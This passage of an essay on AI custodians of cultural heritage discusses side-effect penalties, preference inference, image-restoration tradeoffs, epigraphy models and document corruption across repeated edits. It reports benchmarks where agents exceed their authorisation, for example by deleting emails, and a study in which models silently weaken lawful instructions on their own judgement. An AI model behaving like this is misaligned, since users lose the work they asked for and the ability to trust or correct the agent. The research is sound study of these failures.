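The paper also proposes defining side effects by how they change which future tasks are possible. Breaking a vase matters because somebody might want to put flowers in it later, so the agent receives a bonus for keeping such tasks achievable. An agent that received this bonus without any baseline took the sushi from the customer again, since nobody can use eaten sushi for anything. The idea is attractive for heritage, where people often say they are keeping things for later generations, but a custodian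 built like this agent would have the same reason to bring a Zuni war god in out of the rain. The agent left the sushi alone only when the researchers stopped counting future tasks that would have become impossible anyway, which again required them to specify what would happen by default.

### Reading people's wishes from what they left behind

All these penalties use the baseline as a neutral point of comparison. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, instead treat the state of the world as evidence of what people want. By the time a robot arrives, people have usually spent years arranging a place to suit themselves. If a fragile vase is still standing in a busy room, somebody has probably been taking care not to knock it over. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a spotless carpet beside a paved path, from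 which a robot could reasonably infer that it should use the path too.

The robot works backwards from the state of the room to a person's preferences. It assumes that this person, Alice, has been acting in the room for some number of steps and usually chooses what suits her best. For each set of preferences she might have, it calculates how likely she would be to leave the room as the robot found it, adding up the probabilities of all the sequences of actions that could have led there. It then adopts the preferences that make the room's actual state most likely and combines them with its instructions.

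Shah and colleagues compared this method with two penalties in a set of small simulated rooms. In one room, a robot is told to reach a door, and a toy train running round a track breaks if the robot steps on it. A simple penalty for deviating from the starting state made the robot step on the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. Relative reachability with an inaction baseline protected the train. The new method did too, because nothing in the room's state suggested that Alice wanted the train in any particular place.

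The simple penalty's failure is the main concern for living heritage. An AI system penalized for how much this year's song differed from last year's could get a perfect score by preventing anyone from singing.

In a second room, the train stops unless somebody gives it a new battery every ten steps. Alice began with two batteries, and the robot finds the train still running with only one battery left. When the robot's instruction mentioned only the door, both penalties counted using up a battery as a side effect, so the robot let the train stop. With the new method, the robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and gave it the last battery. Keeping one thing the same can require using up another, as the shrine's carpenters use up trees.

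The robot also inferred that Alice didn't want batteries, because it saw the room only once and could hardly distinguish that preference from wanting a working train. The mistake did no harm there, but it could elsewhere. A system that examined the sooty walls of Mogao's Cave 454 could not tell from the soot alone whether worshippers had wanted dark walls or only wanted to burn incense.

In a third room, the method failed where both penalties succeeded. The vase stood directly on the robot's route but far from any route Alice would have taken. The fact that she hadn't broken it was no evidence that she cared about it, so the robot broke it. When the researchers made the robot uncertain about where Alice had started, it avoided the vase, because it then considered routes on which she would have had to go round it. The same problem is common with heritage. An older painting underneath the shrine's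 mural, for example, may have survived because nobody knew it was there, so its survival doesn't show that anybody values it.

The method also depends on how long the robot assumes people have been at work, which matters for a custom that comes round once a generation. When Shah and colleagues set this period too short, the robot could not tell which of many goals Alice had been pursuing. When they set it too long, the robot still learned what to avoid but underestimated how much she wanted jobs done. Someone who has picked only two apples in a hundred steps presumably isn't very interested in apples. By the same reasoning, a custodian might conclude that the villagers hardly cared about rebuilding the shrine, because they could have done so in any of the last five hundred years and did so only twenty times.

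Neglect can also make the present state of things a poor guide to what people want. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the method from grids to simulated robots, and in some cases a robot could learn a skill from a single snapshot of another robot performing it. The paper acknowledges that a messy room doesn't show how clean its owner would like it to be, because the owner may just be busy. Similarly, a third of the shrine's mural has flaked off, but the villagers may have been short of money rather than indifferent. If few people now speak the song's language because schools once punished children for speaking it, its present state mostly reflects what the government wanted. A method that assumes a single Alice shaped the world would attribute the government's wishes to the singers.

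### What would doing nothing mean?

Most of these proposals depend on knowing what counts as inaction. It is easy to imagine a robot in a room standing still. At the shrine, though, the custodian now orders the timber and pays the apprentices for each renewal, so "if the custodian had done nothing" could mean several things.

The baseline could be a village that never installed the custodian. The carpenters would probably have organised the work themselves, so in this baseline the shrine has new posts. The baseline could also be a village where the custodian is in place and does nothing when the renewal is due. Since everyone has left the timber to the custodian, the posts rot. Compared with this second baseline, the renewal is the largest deviation in a generation, and a custodian that minimises deviation will put it off. The second baseline is also easier to program, because it only requires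 an action called "do nothing".

Driving a car presents a simpler version of the same difficulty. On a winding road, a system that does nothing will crash. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a stepwise penalty would then not discourage the system from spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Similarly, if the shrine's wall would collapse without the custodian's pumps, the custodian could scratch the mural without penalty. Lindner and colleagues concluded in 2021 that designers must find safe baselines for tasks that need continuous control before they use such penalties there. The difficulty comes from the task itself, so a more capable system would still face it.

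Greater capability could even make this problem worse. A system that models consequences in great detail will predict that almost any action changes almost everything a little. Hiring one carpenter instead of another affects who eats together during the renewal, and so who learns which verse. If every such change counts as deviation, the safest plan is to hire nobody. A less detailed description of the world would help, such as one that records that somebody sings the song but not who. The engineer would then have to decide which details of a tradition are unimportant.

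One solution is to replace inaction with a sensible routine as the default, as Krakovna and colleagues suggest for the car, which could follow the road. At the shrine, the default could be that the carpenters come when the renewal is due and work as they normally do. A custodian that stopped them would then be deviating from the default. This would probably work well for the frame, but only because somebody had already decided that the shrine is something people rebuild. A conservator who cared most about the old timber would write a different default, and the same formula would enforce it. Even the carpenters' default could do harm if it specified the joints too exactly and the carpenters later found a better joint.

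*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes another candidate baseline, which Kosoy proposed in a 2021 blog post. It is how well things would be expected to go if the system always handed its decisions to a human. For the shrine, that means what the village would have done if the custodian had referred every choice back to it. This seems closer to what the council wants than the shrine's condition on the first day or its natural decay. It is also much harder to calculate, especially if the villagers disagree, and after twenty years of leaving things to the custodian they may no longer know how to do the work themselves.

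### From toy worlds to office work

The experiments with sushi and trains are weak evidence about how often a real custodian would misbehave. The worlds were grids of a few squares, which Krakovna and colleagues call simplistic, and the agents had exact predictions of what would happen if they did nothing. The researchers also chose the weight for each penalty that produced the best behaviour on a hidden score of what the designer wanted. A village has no such score, and if it did, it could give that score to the custodian as its objective. The experiments do show that some reasonable-looking formulas reward bad behaviour, and the arithmetic behind this does not depend on the size of the grid.

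The familiar trade-off between preventing harm and being helpful has also appeared in language models, which most of today's AI agents are built on, even though one might hope that models that follow written instructions would understand "leave everything else alone" in the ordinary sense. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could grant one another favours, some of which would harm an absent team. Penalising such harm cut the harmful share of these risky favours from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but the agents also granted fewer favours overall, down from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent.

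*Task Success Is Not Enough* (October 2026) tested what language models do without any penalty. Its benchmark, SABENCH, has 201 office tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes the user has authorised, and a program checks every change the agent makes against the list. Eleven frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, attempted each task once. They made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2 per cent of the 2,211 runs, with rates for individual models ranging from 5.5 to 25.9 per cent.

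Many of these agents did what the user asked but also made changes nobody had requested. In one task, a user asked for a reply to a client's urgent complaint, and four of the eleven models sent the reply but also added a comment to a linked internal ticket. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8 per cent included an unauthorised change. A test that checked only whether the goal was achieved would have passed them.

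The models did worst when the request was ambiguous. For example, a user might ask an agent to forward Alice's email about the "Q3 Plan" when Alice has sent two with that subject. Every model had instructions to ask a question in such cases, but the models made a change before asking in 38.8 per cent of the ambiguous runs, compared with an 8.4 per cent rate of unauthorised changes on the other tasks. This is probably the most relevant result for heritage, because "preserve the shrine" is far more ambiguous than a request to forward one of two emails.

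The researchers also tested an extra instruction to stop and ask before sending anything outside the office or changing something the user had not named. On 115 of the harder tasks, it cut unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 per cent for the three models they tried, but it also lowered the share of completed tasks by 13 to 17 percentage points.

SABENCH measures whether an agent exceeded its authority, whether or not it did any harm, and the researchers warn against applying the rates to other kinds of work. These figures therefore don't estimate how often an AI custodian would damage a mural. The overall rate falls to 7.6 per cent if only changes visible to outsiders count. Three people also judged whether the user had authorised each of 106 possible changes, without seeing the benchmark's answers. They reached a clear majority on only 78, but agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those.

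Newer models still have this problem. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions, such as one that deleted emails when the user had asked only for suggestions. Four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, went beyond their authority in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs. Telling the models to reason for longer made almost no difference. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for the rest, although this doesn't prove that consulting the user caused the lower rate.

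It is less clear whether more capable models overstep more often. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* that models which completed more tasks also exceeded their authority more often, with the best performers doing so in 43 to 61 per cent of runs. These rates are high partly because every task was designed to include a tempting short cut, and some of the models that seldom overstepped also completed few tasks. Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between completing tasks and staying within bounds. Neither result supports assuming that a more capable custodian would be better behaved. The most common fault in Cao and colleagues' tests was gathering more information than the task allowed, usually early on. A custodian that did the same would have recorded the carpenters' private verse before anyone discussed whether it should.

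These benchmarks are also much better at detecting meddling than neglect. An office agent that changes nothing never makes an unauthorised change, though it will fail most of its tasks. If a custodian watched a gutter overflow onto the mural because nobody had listed gutters among its duties, a test like SABENCH would record no violation. The tests are also short, whereas a custodian might make thousands of small decisions over decades, each changing the conditions for the next.

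The office tasks also come with an agreed list of permitted changes, which the council doesn't have. The researchers could write one because most people know roughly what answering a complaint involves, but the villagers disagree about what preserving the shrine involves.

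## Can an AI reconstruction look complete and stay true to the evidence?

Suppose the villagers agree to leave the wall untouched and have the custodian make a picture of the whole procession, including the missing third, to show on a screen beside the shrine. They want the picture to look like a finished mural and to be accurate. The custodian can manage both where the old photographs are clear, but generally not where they are blurred or missing, and better software would not change that.

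Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved this for image restoration in general. They separated two things that people often mean by a good restoration. Distortion is the difference between a reconstruction and the lost original. Perceptual quality is how closely a method's reconstructions, as a group, resemble genuine images. By one definition, it is perfect when even the best possible judge could do no better than chance at telling the reconstructions from genuine images. A method could reach that standard by ignoring the damaged picture and returning a random genuine picture, so a natural look is no evidence that a reconstruction is correct.

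The two goals conflict because damage usually leaves more than one possible original. Suppose a raised arm in the procession held either a red banner or a green branch, with equal probability. A system penalised for the square of its errors does best by painting something halfway between the two, a brownish smear that no painter would have put there. Painting either the banner or the branch would look plausible but be badly wrong half the time.

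Blau and Michaeli demonstrated this with a hundred small black-and-white images, mostly handwritten digits with a few blanks, which they covered in random noise. The method with the smallest squared error produced blurry images. Another method chose the most probable original for each noisy image, which avoided the blur, but it returned more and more blanks as the noise increased. The conflict generally remains however error is measured, though it disappears in special cases, such as when the surviving evidence determines the original exactly.

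### The price of a convincing picture

For squared error, Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, worked out exactly how much accuracy a natural look costs:

D(P) = D* + (max(P* − P, 0))²

- P is the largest permitted gap between the reconstructions as a group and genuine originals as a group. To measure it, pair reconstructions with originals so that the pairs are as close as possible overall, average the squared differences, and take the square root. (This is called the Wasserstein-2 distance.) If P is 0, the two groups are statistically identical.
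- D(P) is the smallest average squared error that any method can achieve while keeping the gap within P.
- D* is the smallest average squared error when nobody cares how the result looks. The method that achieves it averages all the possible originals, giving more weight to the likelier ones.
- P* is the gap that this averaging method leaves.
- The max(…, 0) means that permitting a gap larger than P* brings no further reduction in error.

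For example, suppose the original brightness of one patch of the mural follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A faded photograph gives a reading of the patch, with a random error that also has a variance of 1. The best estimate is half the reading, because half the variation in such readings is error. Its average squared error, D*, is 0.5. But these estimates have a variance of only 0.5, so the reconstructed mural would have too few strong lights and darks. The gap between two bell curves with the same average is the difference between their standard deviations, so P* is 1 − √0.5, or about 0.293.

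A picture with fully natural contrast needs P = 0, which gives an error of D(0) = 0.5 + 0.293², or about 0.586. The custodian can produce it by dividing each reading by 1.41 instead of 2. This picture has 17 per cent more error than the best estimate, which many villagers would probably accept. They could also close only half the gap, for an error of about 0.521. Because the formula squares the amount closed, closing the second half adds three times as much error as closing the first.

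Now suppose that no photograph of the patch survives. The best estimate is 0 everywhere, a flat, neutral fill with an error of 1. The fill has no variation, so P* is also 1, and D(0) = 1 + 1 = 2. On average, a convincing invention has twice the squared error of the flat fill.

The same calculation works for better and worse photographs:

| Variance of the photograph's error | Best estimate (D*) | Best natural-looking picture (D(0)) | Extra error for the natural look | One plausible original drawn at random |
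|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0.10 | 0.103 | 3% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.586 | 17% | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 1.368 | 52% | 1.80 |
| No photograph | 1.00 | 2.00 | 100% | 2.00 |

The Venice Charter's rule that restoration stops where conjecture begins fits the two ends of this table well. When the evidence is good, a convincing repair loses almost no accuracy, and when there is none, leaving a neutral gap is much more accurate. Between those ends, there is no definite point where conjecture begins. Even the best photograph in the table leaves some guessing, so someone must decide how much extra error is acceptable, perhaps separately for each part of the picture.

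Many recent image systems work roughly like the method in the last column, picking at random one of the originals that the evidence still allows. Freirich and colleagues show that this gives twice the smallest possible error, and that another method can often produce equally natural images with less error. For the faded photograph, picking at random gives an error of 1, compared with 0.586 for the better method.

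Newer systems let people choose a compromise between low error and a natural look. In *Flow Map Denoisers*, Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra (2026) trained a single model with a control that moves its output from one to the other. When the data follow a simple bell curve, the control achieves the best possible trade-off exactly, and it behaved similarly on photographs of human and animal faces. A custodian with such a control would still need somebody to set it. If the council trained the custodian on tourists' ratings, it would probably favor a natural look over low error.

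Squared error also leaves out much of what the village cares about. If the custodian drew the whole procession a centimetre too far to the left, the error could be large, but few people would mind. Giving the headman somebody else's face would change only a few patches, but it could mislead the village about its own history. The formula also treats a grey fill as an estimate of what was there, although no visitor would think the painter had left a grey hole in the procession. Visitors could mistake an invented face for the painter's work, so the formula probably understates the case for leaving some gaps visible.

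### A removable mask

Alex Kachkine, an engineering graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a self-taught restorer, has found a way to put an AI reconstruction on the damaged painting itself. *Physical restoration of a painting with a digitally-constructed mask* (Kachkine, 2025) describes a trial on a badly damaged late-fifteenth-century oil painting attributed to an artist known only as the Master of the Prado Adoration. A printed mask filled 5,612 damaged regions with 57,314 colours, and applying it took 3.5 hours.

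MIT News' *Have a damaged painting?* describes how Kachkine restored a painting using printed films. Kachkine cleaned the painting by traditional methods, scanned it, and used existing AI tools to produce an image of how it had probably looked. Kachkine's own software then mapped the areas to fill and the colours they needed. A printer put the colours on one very thin film and the same pattern in white on another, because the colours need white behind them to show properly. Kachkine aligned the layers by hand and fixed them to the painting with varnish.

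*Physical restoration of a painting with a digitally-constructed mask* estimates in its abstract that its method was 66 times faster than retouching by hand, but nobody retouched the painting by hand for comparison. The supplement assumes that a conservator would mix 12,118 colours at 30 seconds each and paint 157,631 tiny areas at three seconds each, for a total of 232.4 hours. Other assumptions in the supplement give anything from two hours of unacceptably crude work to more than five years. The comparison also leaves out cleaning and structural repair. The time saving is still probably large, since Kachkine once spent nine months working part-time on a painting with a similar number of losses. About 70 per cent of the paintings in institutional collections are out of public view, partly because treatment costs so much.

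Some of the 5,612 repairs are better supported by evidence than others. They average about 12 square millimetres, and for many, the surrounding paint is a good guide to the missing colour. It was not a good guide for the face of the infant Jesus. *Mechanical engineer develops AI-generated digital masks to restore damaged paintings* (Hatfield, 2025) reports that Kachkine copied the infant's head from *The Presentation in the Temple*, a painting in Washington by the same master.

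The borrowed head was a sensible guess, but not the only one possible, since Kachkine chose it from infants in three of the master's paintings, all at almost the same scale as the damaged one. The attribution to this master rests on style, size and history, without the chemical and infrared tests that a rigorous attribution would need. According to the supplement, it was made only to find similar pictures from which to borrow features. A related painting by Martin Schongauer helped to show what might have been in the missing areas, but the painter of the damaged version had changed the infant's limbs and the faces. The head therefore belongs near the bottom of the table, with the cases where a picture can look convincing but be badly wrong.

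### What comes off and what does not

Kachkine tested a prototype of the film by leaving it on the painting for two months and then peeling it off. A layer of varnish separates the mask from the paint, and a swab of alcohol or white spirit loosens any spots that stick. According to the supplement, peeling can put considerable force on the paint in places, and nobody yet knows how the film will age over a century. But the film is probably easier to remove than most retouching. The digital file also records exactly what Kachkine added, so a future conservator can tell which parts are new.

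The cleaning done before the mask is applied cannot be undone. Kachkine dissolved old varnish and washed away watercolour from an earlier, unfinished restoration, which had included the infant's face. In limited areas Kachkine scraped off epoxy with a scalpel or tweezers, stopping where the nearby paint might shatter. The earlier retouching was crude, and a conservator planning to retouch by hand might well have removed it too. But if masks make restoration cheap, museums may clean thousands of paintings they would otherwise have left alone.

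A restoration may also be hard to reverse in viewers' minds. Removing the film would expose the damaged panel again, but people who had seen the infant with the Washington face would probably keep imagining that face, and photographs of the restored version would still circulate. This matters more for the shrine than for a painting few people had seen before its restoration, because the village's children might grow up thinking they knew who had led the procession.

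*Old masters, new methods* (Roy, 2026) reports that Hartmut Kutzke, a chemist at the University of Oslo's Museum of Cultural History, thinks the method may narrow the gap between conservation ethics and restoration practice because the film can be removed. But Smithsonian magazine's *Graduate Student Develops an A.I.-Based Approach to Restore Time-Damaged Artwork* also reports his point that a conservator might prefer to reattach loose paint in its original place rather than remove it and retouch. Kutzke wants more research on how the varnish affects the painting. Kachkine thinks conservators should take part at every stage.

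The mask would be a poor choice for the shrine's wall. It doesn't stabilise physical damage, and Nature Asia (2025) reports that it currently works only on smooth, varnished paintings. Applying it requires pressure, which could easily damage the paint on flaking plaster.

### Missing words

Epigraphers, who study ancient inscriptions, have long had their own version of a neutral fill. When they know roughly how many letters are missing but not which ones, they print a hyphen or a dot for each. They put conjectures in square brackets so that readers can see which words survive on the stone.

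*Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks* (Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues, 2022) describes Ithaca, an AI system from Google DeepMind that suggests missing text in Greek inscriptions and estimates where and when people wrote them. To test it, the researchers hid between one and ten characters of undamaged text, so they knew the right answer. Ithaca's first suggestion was right 62 per cent of the time. Two experts working without it were right 25 per cent of the time, though they could search the same inscriptions for parallels. When they also had Ithaca's twenty best suggestions, ranked by probability, they reached 72 per cent.

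Its successor for Latin, Aeneas, appeared in *Nature* in 2025. Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025) describes a system trained on more than 176,000 inscriptions. It converts each inscription into a list of numbers that captures its wording, language, date and place, and uses these numbers to find similar inscriptions, which historians call parallels. Other parts of the system suggest missing text and estimate the date, and another uses photographs as well as text to predict which of 62 Roman provinces an inscription came from.

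Aeneas identified the right province 72 per cent of the time, and its dates were within about 13 years of historians' date ranges. For gaps of up to ten characters, the correct text was among its top twenty suggestions 73 per cent of the time, falling to 58 per cent when the length of the gap was unknown. A historian still has to pick the correct text out of the twenty, and quite often it isn't there.

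Twenty-three people with expertise in inscriptions, from master's students to professors, also tried Aeneas on 60 inscriptions. They first worked alone, and then with either its parallels or both its parallels and its predictions. Working alone, they had a character error rate of 39 per cent in their restorations, according to ZME Science's *Google’s DeepMind builds AI that helps archaeologists piece together Roman writings*. *AI for the ancient world* (Evans, 2025) reports that historians with Aeneas restored texts and identified their origin better than either historians or Aeneas alone. They found its parallels a useful starting point in 90 per cent of cases, and their confidence in key tasks rose by 44 per cent. Some of the improvement may have come from practice or a second look, since everyone worked unaided first.

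Tests like these can make gaps look easier to fill than they are. In Ithaca's tests, the researchers chose which letters to hide, but damage by weather, builders and vandals is not random. Romans sometimes chiselled out a disgraced person's name, for example, and the usual wording around such a gap would not be enough to identify the person.

One of the Aeneas project's own examples shows how much a restoration can depend on which words are missing. The researchers removed two words from the text of an intact altar from Mainz, in Germany, and Aeneas offered five restorations. A critical blog post, *The emperor's new clothes* (2025), points out that the second suggestion was correct, but the first left a blank that made the sentence nonsensical. One of the removed words was also very easy to guess, because the word after it appears 2,976 times in a large database and follows that same word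 in 2,920 of them. Overall accuracy can't be judged from a single altar. But a system that learns what inscriptions usually contain will tend to restore the usual phrase, and a historian may be most interested in the rare stone where the carver wrote something else.

Evans, a classicist, thinks that filling gaps in inscriptions may be Aeneas's most exciting ability but is probably its least useful one for research. Such a restoration is as speculative as a human expert's and can mislead unwary readers just as easily. Evans expects much more from the search for parallels, because it leads historians to other real inscriptions, which they can check.

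### Do the suggestions lead experts astray?

People who see a suggested answer may stay too close to it even when they have good reason to reject it, which psychologists call anchoring. The Ithaca results are mildly reassuring, because the two experts were right more often than Ithaca's first suggestion, so they cannot simply have copied it. But average accuracy can rise even if anchoring does harm in some cases. With gaps of known length, the correct text was missing from Aeneas's list 27 per cent of the time. A historian who chose from the list in those cases would have been wrong, but might have found the correct text without it.

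The rise in confidence is also hard to interpret. It is welcome if historians became more confident mainly when they were right, but worrying if they became just as confident when wrong. Researchers could test this directly by giving some historians a list of suggestions with the right answer removed and comparing their restorations with those of historians who had no list. They could also ask historians to write down their own restoration before seeing the suggestions, which would be a sensible habit in ordinary work too.

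*Ithaca Revisited* (Locaputo, Brunello and colleagues, 2026) found that Ithaca's performance varied with the size and position of the gap and with the inscription's origin and topic. A single accuracy figure can therefore make a system look much more reliable than it is on an unusual text. Ithaca also did substantially better than GPT-5, a general-purpose language model, even when GPT-5 had relevant examples to work from. That result may not hold for newer general models.

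The developers of Aeneas have since connected it and Ithaca to Google's Gemini model, so that historians can ask questions in ordinary language. In *Conversing with antiquity*, Sommerschield, Tsangalidou and Assael tried this on a lead tablet from Bath, in England, on which a woman named Basilia cursed whoever had stolen her silver ring. The system placed the tablet within the dates and region that historians had proposed, and explained which features of the text supported this. They write that the explanation "begins to resemble a piece of epigraphic commentary". Unlike a bare date, an explanation gives historians reasoning they can check. But fluent commentary can make a weak guess look settled, much as a well-painted face can. The paper's three case studies demonstrate the system but don't measure whether its explanations make historians more accurate.

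### Showing what is uncertain

An AI system can avoid false certainty by showing several possible answers, as Aeneas does with dates. Historians have long disagreed about when the Emperor Augustus's account of his achievements was written, and Aeneas produced a small peak of probability at about 10–1 BC and a larger one at AD 10–20. In Science News' *AI reveals new details about a famous Latin inscription*, Yannis Assael, one of the project's leaders, calls this "a new way of modeling historical uncertainty". Averaging the two peaks could have given a date in between that neither side would defend, just as averaging the banner and the branch gives a brown smear.

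The same approach works for pictures. The custodian's screen could show the procession with the banner, then with the branch, keeping the parts supported by evidence the same in both. A version drawn at random has a larger expected error than the best estimate, but a set of versions shows which parts are uncertain. For Kachkine's painting, a museum could show all three of the master's infants on a screen beside the panel. However, several versions can share a mistake. If the attribution is wrong, all three infants come from the wrong artist, and showing all three would only make the display look more cautious than it was. People may also remember whichever version they see first.

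Visible marks work better on an object that can show only one version. Hatfield reports that viewers can clearly see the mask's repairs, and a gallery visitor can compare a repair with the old paint beside it. But marking where a repair is does not show how good the evidence for it was. The mask uses the same kind of printed dot to fill a scratch in a blue robe, where the colour is obvious, and to replace the infant's missing face. Brandi's combination of hatching and flat tones would distinguish the two.

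In an October 2026 essay for *Guangming Daily*, Li Yang, dean of the School of Arts at Peking University, proposed a more detailed system. Li argues that AI should help people explore several possible pasts, within the limits of reliable sources, instead of announcing one answer. Li would divide reconstructed images into three layers: information supported by surviving objects and documents, scholarly inference and hypotheses, and imaginative material made for artistic purposes. The layers could be connected, but viewers should always be able to tell them apart. Each generated image should also come with an account of which parts come from the original remains, which from expert judgement, and which from an algorithm.

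This would work well on the shrine's screen. Visitors could switch off the imagined headman to see the parts of the procession supported by evidence, then switch off the inferences to see only the paint and the photographs. The village could make the imagined layer as lively as it liked, because nobody would have to defend it as history.

The layers would not always be easy to separate, though. The infant's head in Kachkine's painting is a copy of real fifteenth-century paint that an expert chose and software moved into place. It is good evidence of how the master painted one infant but weaker evidence of how this infant looked. Knowing who or what made each part would not establish how reliable it is, since an algorithm can draw a well-supported inference and an expert can make things up. A useful record would therefore list each part's origin and the strength of the evidence for it separately.

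Even the evidence layer can contain old guesses. Ithaca's training text included the conjectures that earlier editors had put in square brackets. Keeping them was reasonable, because removing them would have left much less text to learn from. But when Ithaca's suggestion agrees with an editor's, the agreement is weaker confirmation if Ithaca learned from similar guesses by that editor. The shrine's custodian could create the same problem by training a system on its own pictures of the procession. Labels would help prevent this only if they stayed attached to the images, and a visitor's photograph of the screen would show the headman without a label for the layer he came from.

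## What happens to texts, images and languages that pass through AI systems?

The shrine's custodian will also handle undamaged material. Suppose the village archive holds the words of the song as forty people sang them, along with tunes in musical notation and patterns for the procession sashes. Over the years, the custodian will sort verses by singer, merge lists, convert everything to new file formats, and write translations and summaries. Each time, it could change something by accident.

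### Twenty edits later

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how much such accidents add up. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents from 52 fields of work, including music notation, genealogy and textile patterns. Checking thousands of edited documents by hand would have taken too long, so they paired every editing task with its inverse. In one task, a model splits a charity's accounts into a separate file for each category of spending, and in the next it merges those files back into one, in date order. A perfect editor would recover the original accounts. Ten such pairs make 20 edits, each starting from the previous edit's output.

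For each field, the researchers wrote a program that compares the meaning of the final document with that of the original. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg does not lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score a lot.

After 20 edits, the three best of the 19 models scored 80.9 per cent (Gemini 3.1 Pro), 73.1 per cent (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 71.5 per cent (GPT 5.4), losing about a quarter of the content on average. The average loss across all 19 models was half. Python code was the only field in which most models scored at least 98 per cent, the researchers' threshold for being ready for such work.

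A document that loses about 1 per cent per edit is down to 81 per cent after 20 edits, and to finish above 98 per cent it can lose only 0.1 per cent each time. The actual losses varied much more from edit to edit. About 80 per cent of the damage came from a few pairs of edits that each removed ten points or more, while in other rounds the document came back nearly perfect. Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one of these large failures in 38 per cent of its runs. Someone who checked the first few edits would often have found nothing wrong and might reasonably have stopped checking.

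The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the stronger ones mostly kept the right number of items but got their contents wrong, which is harder to notice. An archivist with forty versions of a song could find that one was missing by counting, but would have to read them all to discover that one singer's version now included another's verse.

When Laban and colleagues gave four of the models tools to read and write files and run code, their final scores fell by about six points on average, partly because the models still often rewrote files themselves instead of running a program to make the change. Longer documents were also damaged more. GPT 5.4 finished with 91 per cent of the shortest documents intact but only 60 per cent of the longest, which were ten times as long. In a small separate trial with images, the best of nine models finished at about 30 per cent.

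These figures probably exaggerate what would happen in a well-run archive. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published after the paper attracted attention, describes the benchmark as a stress test and points out that commercial systems can reduce the damage by checking their work. The models are also no longer the newest, and progress has been quick. GPT 4o, from November 2024, finished with 14.7 per cent, and GPT 5.4 came out 16 months later.

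More recent models do very well on shorter jobs. Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *WordEval*, tested AI systems on 642 editing tasks in Microsoft Word, checking both that the requested change had been made and that certain things around it had stayed the same. Claude Code running Opus 5 passed 87.1 per cent of the tasks, compared with an average of 82.8 per cent for three people. Its lead was larger on tasks that combined several edits, where it passed 84.4 per cent and the people passed 69.4 per cent. But seven other AI systems did worse than the people overall, and none of the tasks involved editing the same document twenty times.

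How much a text loses depends on the kind of task as well as its length. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, passed short briefs of twelve facts each through six hand-offs, and at each one a model rewrote the previous version. A strong model kept at least 97 per cent of the facts in every format, and all of them when told to convey every fact and leave names, numbers and codes unchanged. A very small model kept 61 to 82 per cent. Zeng suggests that the severe losses in other experiments arise when each stage has to transform the material rather than pass it on. This fits the DELEGATE-52 results, where splitting and merging files were among the hardest tasks. Careful copying also preserves mistakes. When Zeng inserted a wrong name halfway through the small model's chains, it was still there three hand-offs later in at least 83 per cent of them.

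A model may also change a text because the content conflicts with the model's own judgement. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful business instructions, such as writing up already negotiated payment terms, and counted how often they weakened or altered what the user wanted without mentioning it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 42.8 per cent of the prompts and Claude Fable 5.2 on 29.7 per cent, while the other 13 models averaged 5.8 per cent. AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude models' changes, and about three-quarters of the replies included an admission that the model had substituted its own judgement.

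These rates may not carry over from business documents to songs. But harvest songs are often rude, and a custodian might deliberately soften a verse about the next village if it judged the verse unkind. The villagers would probably mind this more than an accidental error, and it would be harder to catch because the softened translation would still read well.

### Keep the original somewhere else

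A simple remedy for all the accidental losses in DELEGATE-52 is to keep an original that the AI system cannot alter. A custodian that ruined its working copy could then start again.

Hoang (2026), in *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, shows how much accuracy can suffer when a model retypes data. Hoang's company has an AI assistant that helps people find flights they can book with loyalty points. In one version, the model reads the table of flights and retypes it with each answer. In the other, the table stays in storage. The model only works out what the customer is asking for, such as afternoon departures, and an ordinary program picks out the matching rows. Over 339 scored answers each, the version that retyped the table was completely right 45.7 per cent of the time, and the version that kept it in storage was completely right 92.3 per cent of the time.

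The size of the table explained most of the difference. When Hoang asked the same question about longer stretches of the same tables, the retyping version fell from 83 per cent correct with five rows to 6 per cent with a hundred, while the other version was correct every time. A more capable model raised the retyping version's overall score from 46 to 72 per cent, at five times the cost per answer. Hoang was testing his own product, mostly with small or older models, and scored an answer as zero if a single row was missing. The advantage still makes sense, because a model that never retypes a record cannot misspell it. It can, however, misunderstand the request and fetch a real verse by the wrong singer.

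Archivists already have a simple way to tell whether a stored file has changed. They compute a checksum, a short string of characters that depends on everything in the file, and compute it again later. If even one letter has changed, the two checksums will almost certainly differ. This works only for files that nobody is supposed to edit. When a file is meant to be edited, a program can check that the protected parts stayed the same. In a test reported in *DocOps* (2026), such programs caught 174 of 180 faults deliberately introduced into correctly edited documents. It would also help to measure how much a system changed beyond what the task required. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) does this for computer code by counting surplus changes to the text.

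An intact original is not much use if nobody can find it, though, and AI systems are likely to write many of the catalogue entries. RISE, a research service at the University of Basel, tests how well models extract authors, dates and other publication details from images of historical documents. The best five runs all scored between 80 and 83, and newer models had barely overtaken older ones. Two runs of Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 78.67 and 31.63. A village that tried its cataloguing system once and liked the result could get a much worse one the next time.

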